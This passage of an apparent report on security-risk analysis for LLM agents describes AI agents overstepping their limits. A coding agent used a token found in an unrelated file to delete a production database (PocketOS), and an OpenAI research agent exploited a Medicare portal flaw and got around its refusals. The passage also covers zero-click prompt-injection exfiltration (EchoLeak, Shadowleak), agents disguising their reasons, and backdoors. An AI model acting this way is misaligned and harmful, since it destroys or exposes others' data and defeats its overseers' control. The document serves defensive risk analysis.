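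*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the weakness into four parts: an outsider could send the user an email, Copilot had access to the organisation's content, the model followed instructions in text that Copilot retrieved, and the output could trigger a request to an outside server. In Aim's demonstration, which required no click from the user, Copilot retrieved data unrelated to the email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe.

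*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim found the weakness in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered related problems in May, and had closed them by the time Aim published in June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to Microsoft having to find the right teams and explain a new kind of weakness to them. Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

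In the four-part description, the outsider is the threat source, the disclosure is the action and the company's data is the asset. The vulnerability could be any of the four ingredients, since removing any one would have stopped the demonstration. But people want to receive email from outside and want the assistant to search their files, so in practice the defender chooses between changing how the model handles text and closing the route out. Only the route out is ordinary software, so engineers can close it and then test the fix.

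The CVE record uses categories designed for other kinds of software. The copy in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has no version number for the affected product. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install and no old version to look for. The record's weakness class is CWE-74, a failure to neutralise "special elements" before passing text to another component. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, has the narrower class CWE-77, command injection. Special elements are usually characters such as quotation marks and semicolons, which a program can remove or make harmless, but a prompt injection can consist entirely of ordinary English.

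The severity scores differ too. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a weakness from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high. Both agree that an attacker could exploit it over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without help from the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Microsoft also recorded a small effect on data integrity and marked the "scope" as changed, meaning that the harm crosses from the vulnerable component into something under a separate authority.

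Under the CVSS formula, the change of scope alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. The scorers therefore disagree mainly about whether an assistant and the files it can read are one system or several. The architecture determines the answer for most software, but it's a matter of judgement for an AI agent that reaches many systems through one account.

The number also covers only one product. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related weakness, Shadowleak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. As with EchoLeak, an email carried hidden instructions and the data left in a web request. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed Shadowleak in August 2025, separately from Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, and neither fix protects the purchasing AI agent.

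Gruss attributes all such cases to AI agents processing trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He expects that a lasting solution will require either models that separate the two or mandatory guardrails in the applications around them. His firm sells guardrails, but the NCSC, which does not, gives much the same diagnosis.

Until somebody builds such a model, a company can check whether an AI agent has a dangerous combination of properties. FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* recommends a rule of thumb from Meta called the "Rule of Two". In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. The purchasing AI agent has all three, so under the rule it needs a person's approval, or some other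 reliable check, before an order goes out.

### Weaknesses with nothing to patch

Suppose the IT department set up the AI agent's service account by copying the rights of a human buyer, including the right to change suppliers' bank details, which the agent doesn't need. This mistake is a vulnerability under NIST's definition, which includes weaknesses in internal controls, even though the software isn't defective and grants exactly the rights the administrators entered. An administrator can remove the unneeded right in a few minutes without involving the model's developer.

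Excess permissions increase the damage from a bad transaction, whatever its cause, though they don't cause one by themselves. With the extra right, the outsider or the dishonest buyer could redirect payments instead of only inflating an order, and an honest misreading could put the wrong account number into the vendor database. Cutting excess permissions is an unusually good place to start when the company doesn't know the threat source, because it limits the damage from all three.

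Misjudgement is the harder case. When the model took the quantity from the wrong column, nobody had planted any text, the account's permissions were appropriate, and the ordering system worked as designed. The company could call the model's tendency to misread a vulnerability, but the developer has no faulty line of code to correct. A newer model might still misread other quotes, even if it read this one correctly.

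The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes guidance on software security, includes this kind of failure in its work on AI agents. In one of its scenarios, an AI agent that trades on financial markets misinterprets an instruction and starts making unauthorised, high-risk trades. Staff have no independent way to stop it, so they disconnect the network by hand. OWASP lists the scenario under "example attack scenarios", although it has no attacker.

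OWASP's title for the scenario includes the "inadequate or absent kill switch" as well as the rogue trading. Listing the kill switch as the vulnerability is more useful than listing "poor judgement" because the company can install one. The payroll clerk's missing second signature is the same kind of vulnerability. When a model misjudges, the vulnerability is usually a missing or inadequate control that should have contained the error, and a company can look for it without knowing why the model erred.

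### What the weakness costs in a year: FAIR

A purchasing department with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each of these weaknesses. FAIR can help with this. Its central calculation is:

Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

A threat event is an act that could cause a loss, such as the arrival of a hostile email. In FAIR, vulnerability is the probability that the act succeeds. Multiplying the number of threat events per year by the vulnerability and by the average loss per successful event gives the expected loss per year.

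In an invented example, a company's AI agent reads 24,000 supplier emails a year. One email in 1,000 contains a hostile instruction, so there are 24 threat events a year. The agent follows 5% of these instructions, which causes 1.2 loss events a year. At $40,000 each, the expected annual loss is $48,000. A control that prevents half of the losses would save $24,000 a year, so it would be worth buying at $10,000 a year.

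The $48,000 is an average that no single year will match. If the 24 emails succeed or fail independently, the company has a 29% chance of no losses in a given year and a 34% chance of two or more losses.

The result depends heavily on the 5%. The FAIR Institute puts the vulnerability of an AI agent with all three of Meta's properties, and no human check, at close to 1.0 for targeted prompt injection. With that value, the same 24 emails would cost $960,000 a year. Neither figure is supported by a test, so the company would have to measure the rate on its own AI agent.

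Researchers have built standard tests for this. *AgentRedBench* (2026) attacks AI agents connected to online business software, and earlier benchmarks such as AgentDojo and WASP also test agents against injected text. A success rate from any of these tests describes one model with one set of tools and defences, and it depends on what the testers counted as success. That definition matters because a model that repeats the injected claim in its notes has failed less seriously than one that sends the order.

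The number of attempts matters even more. If attempts are independent, an AI agent that follows 5% of hostile texts has a 40% chance of following at least one of ten different texts, and a 99.4% chance of following at least one of a hundred. A test with one attempt per task can therefore give a very different rate from a test that lets the attacker keep trying, even for the same AI agent. The company should use the test that resembles its own situation. An agent that reads a purchasing department's email, for example, should be tested with repeated attempts, because anybody can email the department a hundred times.

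#### Ten copies of one model

The calculation becomes misleading when the company runs ten purchasing AI agents on the same model. Suppose each attack campaign sends the same text to all ten. The 24 hostile emails a year then amount to 2.4 campaigns.

If the copies succeeded or failed independently, the chance that all ten would follow a given text would be 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If they all respond in the same way, the chance is one in twenty. The expected loss is still $48,000 (2.4 campaigns × 5% × $400,000). But the company now loses nothing in most years and $400,000 about once every eight years, when ten bad orders arrive together, so a reserve sized for one or two would be too small.

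Real copies will probably fall between the two extremes. The company can test how close they come to failing together by sending the same hostile text to all ten.

The expected loss itself rises if attackers can choose their text. Since the company rents its model, an attacker may be able to rent it too, test a hundred versions of the text on it and send the one that works best. If that version succeeds half the time, the expected loss from 24 emails is $480,000. The 5% was an average over many texts, most of which this attacker would never send. Success may also attract more attempts, in which case the two numbers that FAIR multiplies would no longer be independent.

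#### When the AI agent is the source

In FAIR, vulnerability is the probability that a threat agent's capability exceeds the strength of the resistance it meets. The analyst estimates both. This method works for the outsider with the white text, even though much of the resistance is the model's own tendency to ignore such text.

It works less well for a misaligned AI agent. Suppose honest misreadings produce 100 bad orders a year. The AI agent checks every order against the agreed terms before sending it and catches 90 of the bad ones. A human reviewer catches 80% of the remaining ten, so two go out. The analyst records the AI agent's check and the reviewer as two layers of resistance.

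Now suppose the 100 bad orders come from a model that overbuys to avoid shortages. The AI agent's check no longer counts as resistance, because the model that produced the orders also judges whether they are reasonable. If the check catches nothing, all 100 orders reach the reviewer and 20 go out, ten times as many as before. The reviewer may also catch fewer than 80% if the AI agent disguises its reasons for ordering.

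The FAIR Institute suggests using other AI agents as supervisors and a separate model to evaluate drafts. A supervisor built on the same model would share the limitation of the AI agent's own check.

#### Better inputs or a new method

A defender of FAIR can answer that these problems call for better inputs rather than a different formula. The analyst can treat a campaign against ten copies as a single threat event with a loss of $400,000. For misalignment, the analyst can leave the AI agent's own check out of the resistance and set up a separate scenario with its own frequency. FAIR analysts commonly enter ranges rather than single numbers, so they can enter an uncertain success rate as a range too.

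The FAIR Institute's article matches each input to a source of evidence. OWASP's list of threats to AI agents supplies the scenarios, a catalogue of real attacks on AI systems helps estimate the attacker's capability, and a set of technical controls from the software company Databricks helps estimate the resistance.

Its worked example also shows how wrong the inputs can be. An AI agent checks 500 vendors a day and emails them about security problems. The article assumes that one check in 200 produces a harmful email and concludes that this means 2.5 a week. But 500 checks at that rate produce 2.5 a day. At the article's lowest direct cost of $50,000 per incident, the annual loss would be about $46 million, well above its estimate of $6 million to $12 million.

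The one-in-200 rate also combines the model's own errors with successful injections. A company that bought a filter against hostile web pages because of that rate would not know how much of the $46 million loss the filter could prevent. If nine in ten of the harmful emails came from errors, most of the loss would remain even with a perfect filter.

The defenders are right about the formula, but the analyst still has to do most of the work. The multiplication doesn't show that ten AI agents share a model, or that the source and the safeguard are the same system. The analyst has to know this beforehand, and may have to ask the vendor if the model is rented.

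### How severe the weakness is: AIVSS

FAIR requires estimates of how often a loss will occur and how much it will cost, and a team with fifty known weaknesses may not have time to make them for each one. Such teams usually rank weaknesses by CVSS score. CVSS records how an attacker reaches a weakness and how badly exploiting it affects the vulnerable system and the systems beyond it. It does not record whether the software acts without approval or still stores what it read last month.

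OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, AIVSS, adds those entries. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. An assessor begins with the CVSS score of a weakness and then rates the AI agent on ten factors, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1:

- whether it acts without human approval, and how powerful its tools are;
- how far natural language controls it, and how much of its surroundings it uses to choose actions;
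- how much its behaviour varies for the same input, and how hard its choices are to trace;
- whether it keeps memory between sessions, and whether it can take on other identities;
- whether it works with other AI agents, and whether it can modify itself.

The formula has two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the factors determine how much of that gap the uplift covers. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if someone has published a working method and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the company has validated.

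In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant through carefully worded prompts, and the assistant starts to give inaccurate answers. The attack is difficult and does little direct damage, so the CVSS score is 2.1. The assistant gets full marks for natural-language control, use of context, variability, poor traceability, memory and self-modification, half a mark for autonomy, and none for the rest, so the factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. With no mitigation the total is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and raises the severity from low to high.

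For such cases, OWASP advises limiting the AI agent's autonomy, tools and memory rather than focusing on a patch, because most of the score comes from how the company uses the agent. This advice suits prompt injection, where the company often has nothing to patch.

| OWASP's example | CVSS | Sum of factors | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions make an AI agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
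| An AI agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| An employee plants false material in an AI agent's memory | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| An attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The measures that OWASP recommends do not always lower the AIVSS score. In the table's first example, the AI agent has full marks for autonomy. If the company required a person to approve every action, the sum of factors would fall from 9 to 8, but the AIVSS score would still round to 9.9 because the CVSS score is already 9.4 out of 10. If the assessor instead counted the approval as a strong mitigation, the AIVSS score would fall to 6.6, which is below the CVSS score that OWASP describes as the "baseline risk floor". Two careful assessors could therefore give the same agent, with the same safeguard, scores more than three points apart.

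AIVSS also ranks weaknesses less finely than CVSS. OWASP's ten examples range from low to critical on CVSS, three of them critical, while on AIVSS seven are critical and the other three are high. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within the same severity band as equivalent, so a team that ranked the examples by AIVSS would have seven weaknesses tied for first place. All ten examples assume no mitigation, so companies with some mitigation will see more spread in their scores.

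The AIVSS formula can't use EchoLeak's two published scores, 9.3 and 7.5, because they are from version 3.1 of CVSS and the formula requires a score from version 4.0. INCIBE's entry lists the version 4.0 score as pending. An assessor would have to rescore the weakness under version 4.0, which rates effects on the vulnerable system and on other systems separately. That would mean deciding again whether Copilot and the files it reads are one system or several.

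The misread quote is even harder to score, because AIVSS starts from a vulnerability's CVSS score and the misreading has none. An assessor could enter 0 for CVSS and keep the drifting assistant's factors. The formula would then return 6.3, near the top of the medium band, for an AI agent with no known flaw. That number would reflect only how much freedom and memory the company had given the agent, which the ten factors already show.

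## The action: permitted steps that cause harm

A server runs the same command whether an administrator deletes an old database as part of her job or an outsider deletes it illegally. Security records therefore classify actions partly by what happened to the system and partly by whether the person had permission and meant to do it. Permission and intent are both harder to establish for an AI agent.

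### Hacking, misuse and error

Four of the seven VERIS action categories are fairly easy to apply here. Malware is malicious software that alters a device without its owner's informed consent. Social actions deceive or intimidate people, physical actions require someone to be near the equipment, and environmental actions are events such as floods and power failures.

The other three categories, hacking, misuse and error, differ in permission and intent. Hacking is intentional and lacks or exceeds authorisation, while misuse is the abuse of access someone already has. Error is the broadest category. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* defines it as anything people do or leave undone "incorrectly or inadvertently", including misconfigurations, programming errors and malfunctions.

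These three are easy to tell apart in the payroll office. The clerk's theft is misuse and the mistyped digit is error. If a stranger had guessed her password and changed the account numbers, that would be hacking. An incident can involve actions from several categories, so an analyst can record more than one. But each entry is a claim about what happened, and a deletion by an AI agent in April 2026 shows how hard those claims can be to support.

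### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, which is for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. The command erased the storage volume with the production database, which customers were using. Crane says this took nine seconds.

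The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane posted on 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* mistakenly puts the deletion in May.

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the AI agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that Railway's API accepted the request as it would have from any deployment script. The API deleted volumes immediately, whereas a person who deleted one through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

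The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane wrote that they had disappeared with the volume and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On the Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway has since recovered all the data. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so his description of the loss was reasonable then but is now out of date.

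They also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to one workspace or project, though he concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice clear. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and neither limit would have restricted it to that. A token limited to the production project could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

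Crane is the only source for the task in staging, the credential mismatch, the purpose of the token and the rules the AI agent had received. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the AI agent to delete a database, but he probably relied on Crane for that, because Railway's servers received only the request. Press coverage adds little. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, for example, draws on Crane's post.

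The "confession" in Crane's title is the model's answer when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The model said it had guessed that the command would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model's context by then included the result and Crane's question, and it would probably have responded to those by apologising for guessing, whatever had led to the command.

#### Three codes for one deletion

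Hacking fits if the AI agent went beyond its authorisation. PocketOS had made the token for domains, but the agent used it on storage. Misuse fits because the agent was working for PocketOS, on its machine and with its token, and used that access in a way nobody had approved. Error fits if the explanation about staging is correct, because the production data was then lost by mistake.

Intent is difficult to judge partly because it depends on how the analyst describes the action. The AI agent asked Railway to delete a named volume, so it meant to delete a volume, but it may well have deleted the customers' database by mistake. An administrator who deletes the wrong server also means to delete a server, but not that one, and most analysts would readily record this as an error. However, the administrator's job included deleting servers, whereas nobody had asked the AI agent to delete anything.

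Misuse is probably the best entry, with error as a second action. Hacking fits less well because the AI agent was already inside the company and Railway's system let it use the token as it did. The second reason depends on what "authorisation" means.

### What a credential allows and what the principal authorised

Permission is what a system lets a credential do, while authorisation is what the principal has agreed that the AI agent may do. Railway's interface checked the token's permission, which covered the deletion. PocketOS's authorisation covered domain changes with that token and, at most, repairs in staging, so the AI agent went far beyond its authorisation without exceeding its permission. VERIS's definition of hacking uses the word "authorisation", but an analyst's logs usually show only permission.

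The purchasing AI agent has the same gap, since the ordering system does not enforce the 5,000-euro limit in the agent's instructions. The company may also approve a purchase that the agent's account can't make. Suppose a buyer asks for an approved order of 20,000 euros, but the service account's limit is 10,000. The order fails and no harm follows. If the agent then finds a manager's password in a shared folder and uses it to place the order, it makes an approved purchase through access the company never granted.

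For employees, training and custom fill much of the gap. A new clerk knows without a written rule that she shouldn't try keys she finds in other people's drawers. An AI agent's authorisation is often a few lines of text, and they rarely cover the case that matters. The rule in the PocketOS "confession" forbids destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The deletion went through Railway rather than Git, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover it.

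So the company often doesn't decide what it had authorised until after the damage, when it has an interest in the answer. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is believable, but a careless company would say the same. An analyst can reduce the problem by recording permission and authorisation separately, with the token's scope as evidence of permission and the instructions and task as evidence of authorisation.

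### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI got into a health statistics website belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurer Medicare. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products, by giving it research questions to answer from published figures. According to OpenAI's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

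Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The AI agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Reports also give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in California. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface without an account or password.

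OpenAI's descriptions of what the AI agent reached are inconsistent. The 10 September email reported access to parts of internal program files and settings, a list of files, and a small test file that the model created and read back. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Both say OpenAI found no access to individual patients' records.

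Authorisation is less in doubt here than in the PocketOS case. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The portal had given the AI agent no more permission than any visitor has, but a flaw made the server run the commands anyway. The fact that a system carries out a request therefore doesn't prove that its owner permitted it.

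Intent is harder to judge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was accidental, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the site had returned refusals and that the AI agent "found a way around those blocks", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. Both can be right, because Kwon was describing what people at OpenAI wanted, while Albanese was describing the sequence of requests that reached the server.

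VERIS's definition of hacking requires intent but was written for people, so it gives no rule for this case. Hacking still describes the incident better than error does, provided the analyst notes that "intentional" refers to a series of requests aimed at getting data and not to anyone's plan. If only a person's intent counted, the incident would have to be classed as error, since it was not misuse either: nobody had entrusted the AI agent with access to the server. That would put commands run through a server flaw in the same category as the mistyped digit.

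Choosing the actor raises a similar problem. Verizon explains "actor" with the question "Who is behind the event?", which suggests OpenAI. But VERIS does not count people as actors if their only part was a contributory error, and on Kwon's account OpenAI's staff made no other contribution, so the AI agent is the only candidate left.

| VERIS field | PocketOS | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Internal; the variety "Other" is a guess | External; the variety "Other" is a guess |
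| Motive | "NA" if the deletion was an error, otherwise "Other"; a guess | "Other"; a guess |
| Action | Misuse and error; the error is a guess | Hacking; the intent is a guess |
| Asset | Production database, with its backups | The portal's server and its files |
| Attribute | Availability, until Railway recovered the data | Confidentiality, and integrity because the AI agent wrote to the server |

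Most of the guesses are in the fields about the actor and its reasons. The asset and the attribute are more certain in both incidents because the owner of the affected system could examine it.

OpenAI's review also found a less clear case at the Victorian Department of Health. AI agents discovered an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and settings from a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how accessible this information should have been, because that depends on the agency's access policies. The key worked, so the permission existed, but an analyst can't say whether this was an incident without reading those policies, which may not cover this case.

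### Three permitted steps and a disclosure

In both incidents a single request did recognisable damage or broke through a barrier. An AI agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each pass every check.

Suppose a supplier that has lost an order for air filters politely asks the purchasing AI agent how its quote compared with the others. The AI agent reads the competing quotes, as it has to do every week to choose a supplier, and summarises them. It then emails the supplier to say that its price was 12% above the lowest bid. The email also names the lowest bidder and gives its price of 8.40 euros a filter, so the company has disclosed a competitor's confidential price.

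The permission checks worked as the administrators designed them. The database confirmed that the service account may read quotes, and the mail server confirmed that the account may write to this supplier. No system checked the summary, because the model wrote it without making a request to another system. Each check covered one account, one operation and one object, and none covered where the words in the email came from.

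The company can't solve this by removing one of the AI agent's permissions, since the agent needs all of them for ordinary orders. It also can't rely on searching outgoing mail for copied passages, because a summary may share no sentence with its source.

A control that covers the whole sequence would work better. The harness has a record of everything it has put into the context, so it could block email to a supplier once the context contains a competitor's quote. On its own, this rule is too strict, because the AI agent has to compare quotes before it can order from the winner. The company could split the task into two runs. The first compares the quotes and returns only the winner's name and a quantity, in fixed fields. The second starts with an empty context and writes to the supplier. The company would also have to keep the first run from saving prices in the AI agent's memory. Otherwise,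 the competitor's price of 8.40 euros could appear in the second run or in an email a month later.

In VERIS, the disclosure would count as an error that affected confidentiality. That is correct but incomplete, because the entry would not show that the error lay in the combination of steps, and a reader might look for a single faulty step.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS record what adversaries do

Many security teams describe actions in more detail with ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of observed attacks from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques. A tactic is the adversary's objective at some stage of an attack, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way to achieve it. ATLAS is MITRE's companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, and its techniques include prompt injection.

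ATLAS therefore covers the line of white type injected into a supplier's quote, but not the question about competing quotes, because in that case the supplier attacked nobody. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping of VERIS categories to ATT&CK leaves out errors because they are not "intentionally malicious behavior by an adversary". The Center describes misuse as a category that concerns the actor more than any behaviour. Hazard analysts call a harmful step that needs no adversary an unsafe control action, but that term belongs to a different tradition.

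An analyst could still describe the PocketOS deletion using ATT&CK's techniques, which include finding credentials in files and destroying data. But ATT&CK files data destruction under the tactic "impact", where the adversary's aim is to disrupt or damage, and on Crane's account the deletion was a step towards repairing a credential problem. Such differences matter in the Center's own mapping, which sometimes leaves two entries unmatched because their objectives differ, even though they look technically identical. The Medicare intrusion is easier to place, because exploiting a flaw in a public website is a standard technique and the AI agent was trying to get at data. Even there, the entry would suggest an adversary, whereas OpenAI reports that the agent was carrying out a research task.

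This matters less for detection, because an alarm for deleted production volumes works equally well for a criminal and for an AI agent that has made a mistake. It matters more when a company counts its incidents by technique and concludes from the total that criminals are targeting it.

ATT&CK also has gaps when there is an adversary. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, applied it to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions they observed fitted an existing category, but ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and chooses the next one without a person. The case they rated most dangerous was an espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The attackers used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did, but their campaign differed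 because the AI agent ran much of it.

The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so its proportions may not hold for attackers in general. The gap in ATT&CK doesn't depend on those proportions, and Anthropic says it is discussing changes with MITRE. An entry for autonomous operation would help with attackers who direct AI agents, but it would not by itself cover an AI agent that nobody directed to attack.

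### Judging the change and ignoring its source

If permission, authorisation and intent are so hard to establish, a company might do better to leave them out of its controls. Ryan McCurdy, a vice-president at Liquibase, which sells software for managing database changes, makes a similar argument in comments to Global Security Mag: "The source of the change isn't what determines risk. The change itself does." He says a compromised AI agent and a well-behaved one should face the same controls before their actions reach production.

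The PocketOS case supports him. Railway responded by delaying every deletion made through its API by 48 hours, which works whether the request comes from a thief, a tired engineer or an AI agent. Railway could make this change without knowing the reason for the deletion. Crane's demands include a confirmation step that an AI agent can't complete by itself and backups stored away from the data they protect, neither of which depends on the source of the threat.

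The principle is weakest, though, against harm that alters no data. Disclosing the competitor's price changed no record, and the Medicare intrusion consisted largely of reading. According to OpenAI's first email, the AI agent added only a small test file to the server. Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that government systems failed to detect the breach, and a control that looked only for changes would have had very little to detect.

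The same change can also be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. Updating a supplier's bank account number is routine if the supplier has changed banks, but fraudulent if the request came from someone who broke into the supplier's mailbox. The database entry may be identical in both cases, so the company has to check the source by telephoning the supplier.

McCurdy's argument is more moderate than his slogan. He calls identity and permissions "only part of the answer" and wants governance to follow an action through every tool it touches. A company can reasonably apply the same delay to everyone for a deletion or a large payment, but it still needs to log which credential was used, which task the AI agent was working on and which texts were in its context. The delay gives someone time to undo the deletion, but without the log the company won't know whether to correct an instruction,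 replace a token or call the police.

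## The asset: what there is to protect in and around an AI agent

A company could use an AI agent's log to explain a bad order, but the log also contains every quote the agent has read, so it is worth stealing. The log is one of several assets that a company acquires with an agent and may forget to protect. An assessor using the asset-based approach in ISO/IEC 27005 will probably miss threats to any asset that isn't in the inventory.

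### An inventory for the purchasing AI agent

ISO/IEC 27005 divides assets into two kinds. Primary assets are the information and business processes that an organisation values for their own sake. Supporting assets are the things primary assets depend on, such as hardware, software, networks and staff. In the payroll office, the bank details and the monthly pay run are primary, and the payroll program is supporting. A thief may break into the program to steal salaries, and the company would measure its loss by the money taken.

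The purchasing AI agent adds seven entries to the company's inventory:

| Asset | What an attacker could do with it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, if the company holds them | Copy the model, or alter it | Supporting |
| Instructions | Learn the approval limit, or change it | Supporting |
| Memory | Read suppliers' terms, or plant a note that affects later orders | Both |
| Credentials | Place orders without the AI agent | Supporting |
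| Tool connections | Send orders or queries to the wrong system | Supporting |
| Logs | Read old quotes, or erase the traces of an attack | Both |
| The purchasing service | Stop supplies from arriving | Primary as a process; the software is supporting |

This company rents its model, so the developer is responsible for guarding the weights. A company that ran a model on its own servers would have to guard the weights on those servers. If it had also trained the model on its purchasing records, an attacker might be able to recover some of those records from the model.

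The harmless-looking instructions state that any order above 5,000 euros goes to a human buyer. A supplier who learned this could split a large sale into several quotes of 4,900 euros.

Credentials have no value of their own. The key to the service account is worth whatever the ordering system lets its holder buy.

An agent's memory is harder to classify because it has features of both primary and supporting assets. A note that a supplier delivers only on Thursdays is information about the business, which makes it a primary asset. The note can also change later orders, much as a setting, which is a supporting asset, changes what a program does. A remark in a supplier's record doesn't alter how ordinary purchasing software runs, but it may alter how an AI agent acts, so the company has to guard the agent's memory against unauthorised changes as well as unauthorised reading.

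The inventory should also cover what the AI agent can reach, including the company's money, the vendor database and the prices that suppliers quote in confidence. The company had all of these before it had an AI agent, but the service account provides a new way to reach them.

### Intel's asset-centric method

An inventory of assets doesn't show how an attacker could reach them. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), proposes a method for working that out. Like ISO/IEC 27005, it distinguishes two kinds of asset, but it bases the division on the attacker's route. Some assets are valuable in themselves, and others because they protect those assets or lead to them. If a company encrypts its customers' personal data, for example, a thief needs both the data and the key, but the key is valuable only because it decrypts the data.

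The method uses eight types of AI asset. Three belong to the running system: its inputs, its outputs, and any details that come with an output, such as a confidence score. Three go into making the model: the dataset, the model's parameters (which include its weights), and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. The last two are the criteria that developers use to test or monitor the model, and the results of those tests.

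Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also split confidentiality and integrity into finer degrees, and list nine capabilities that an attacker might gain over an asset. Four are ways of reading it: inspecting all of it, inspecting part of it, inferring something about it from indirect signs, and monitoring only whether and how often the system uses it. Four are ways of writing to it: making arbitrary changes, making limited changes, influencing it through something related to it, and contributing, or adding material without being able to read what is already there. The ninth is withholding the asset from its users.

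Prompt injection relies on the ability to contribute to an AI agent's input. The outsider in the supplier's mailbox can write anything he likes in the email, but the email is only one part of the agent's input, and he can't read the company's instructions or the other quotes. Because the output depends on the input, he can also influence the order. He has less control over the input than over the email, and less still over the order, but he may have enough to make the agent buy 4,000 filters.

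#### From assets to vulnerabilities and attacks

The analysis starts with the assets at each stage of building and running the system. For each asset, the security team records which capability each known vulnerability would give an attacker. This can reveal vulnerabilities that the team had missed.

The team can't inspect components from outside, such as a rented model, in the same way, so it writes down what an attacker might have been able to do to each component before it arrived, and gives reasons. The producer's reputation, records of how it built the component, and the amount of outside research on it can all justify more trust. For the purchasing AI agent, the team would state that the company is relying on the developer to have kept strangers away from the weights.

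The paper also breaks known attacks down into the weakest capabilities each one needs. One example is a backdoor in an image filter that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker has to contribute to the training data, so that the filter learns to pass any picture with a certain hidden pattern. He also has to make limited changes to his own advertisements so that they contain the pattern. The attack fails if he can do only one of these, for instance because he can't afford the advertising space.

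The team then compares the two sets of records. An attack is in scope if the attacker could obtain every capability it needs, and the team can see from the records which vulnerabilities would supply those capabilities. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have built software that does the matching. Finally, the team chooses mitigations, which need not be applied at the original weakness. A team worried about a backdoor could check the model's answers against a second model instead of retraining the first.

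#### The case against starting from known attacks

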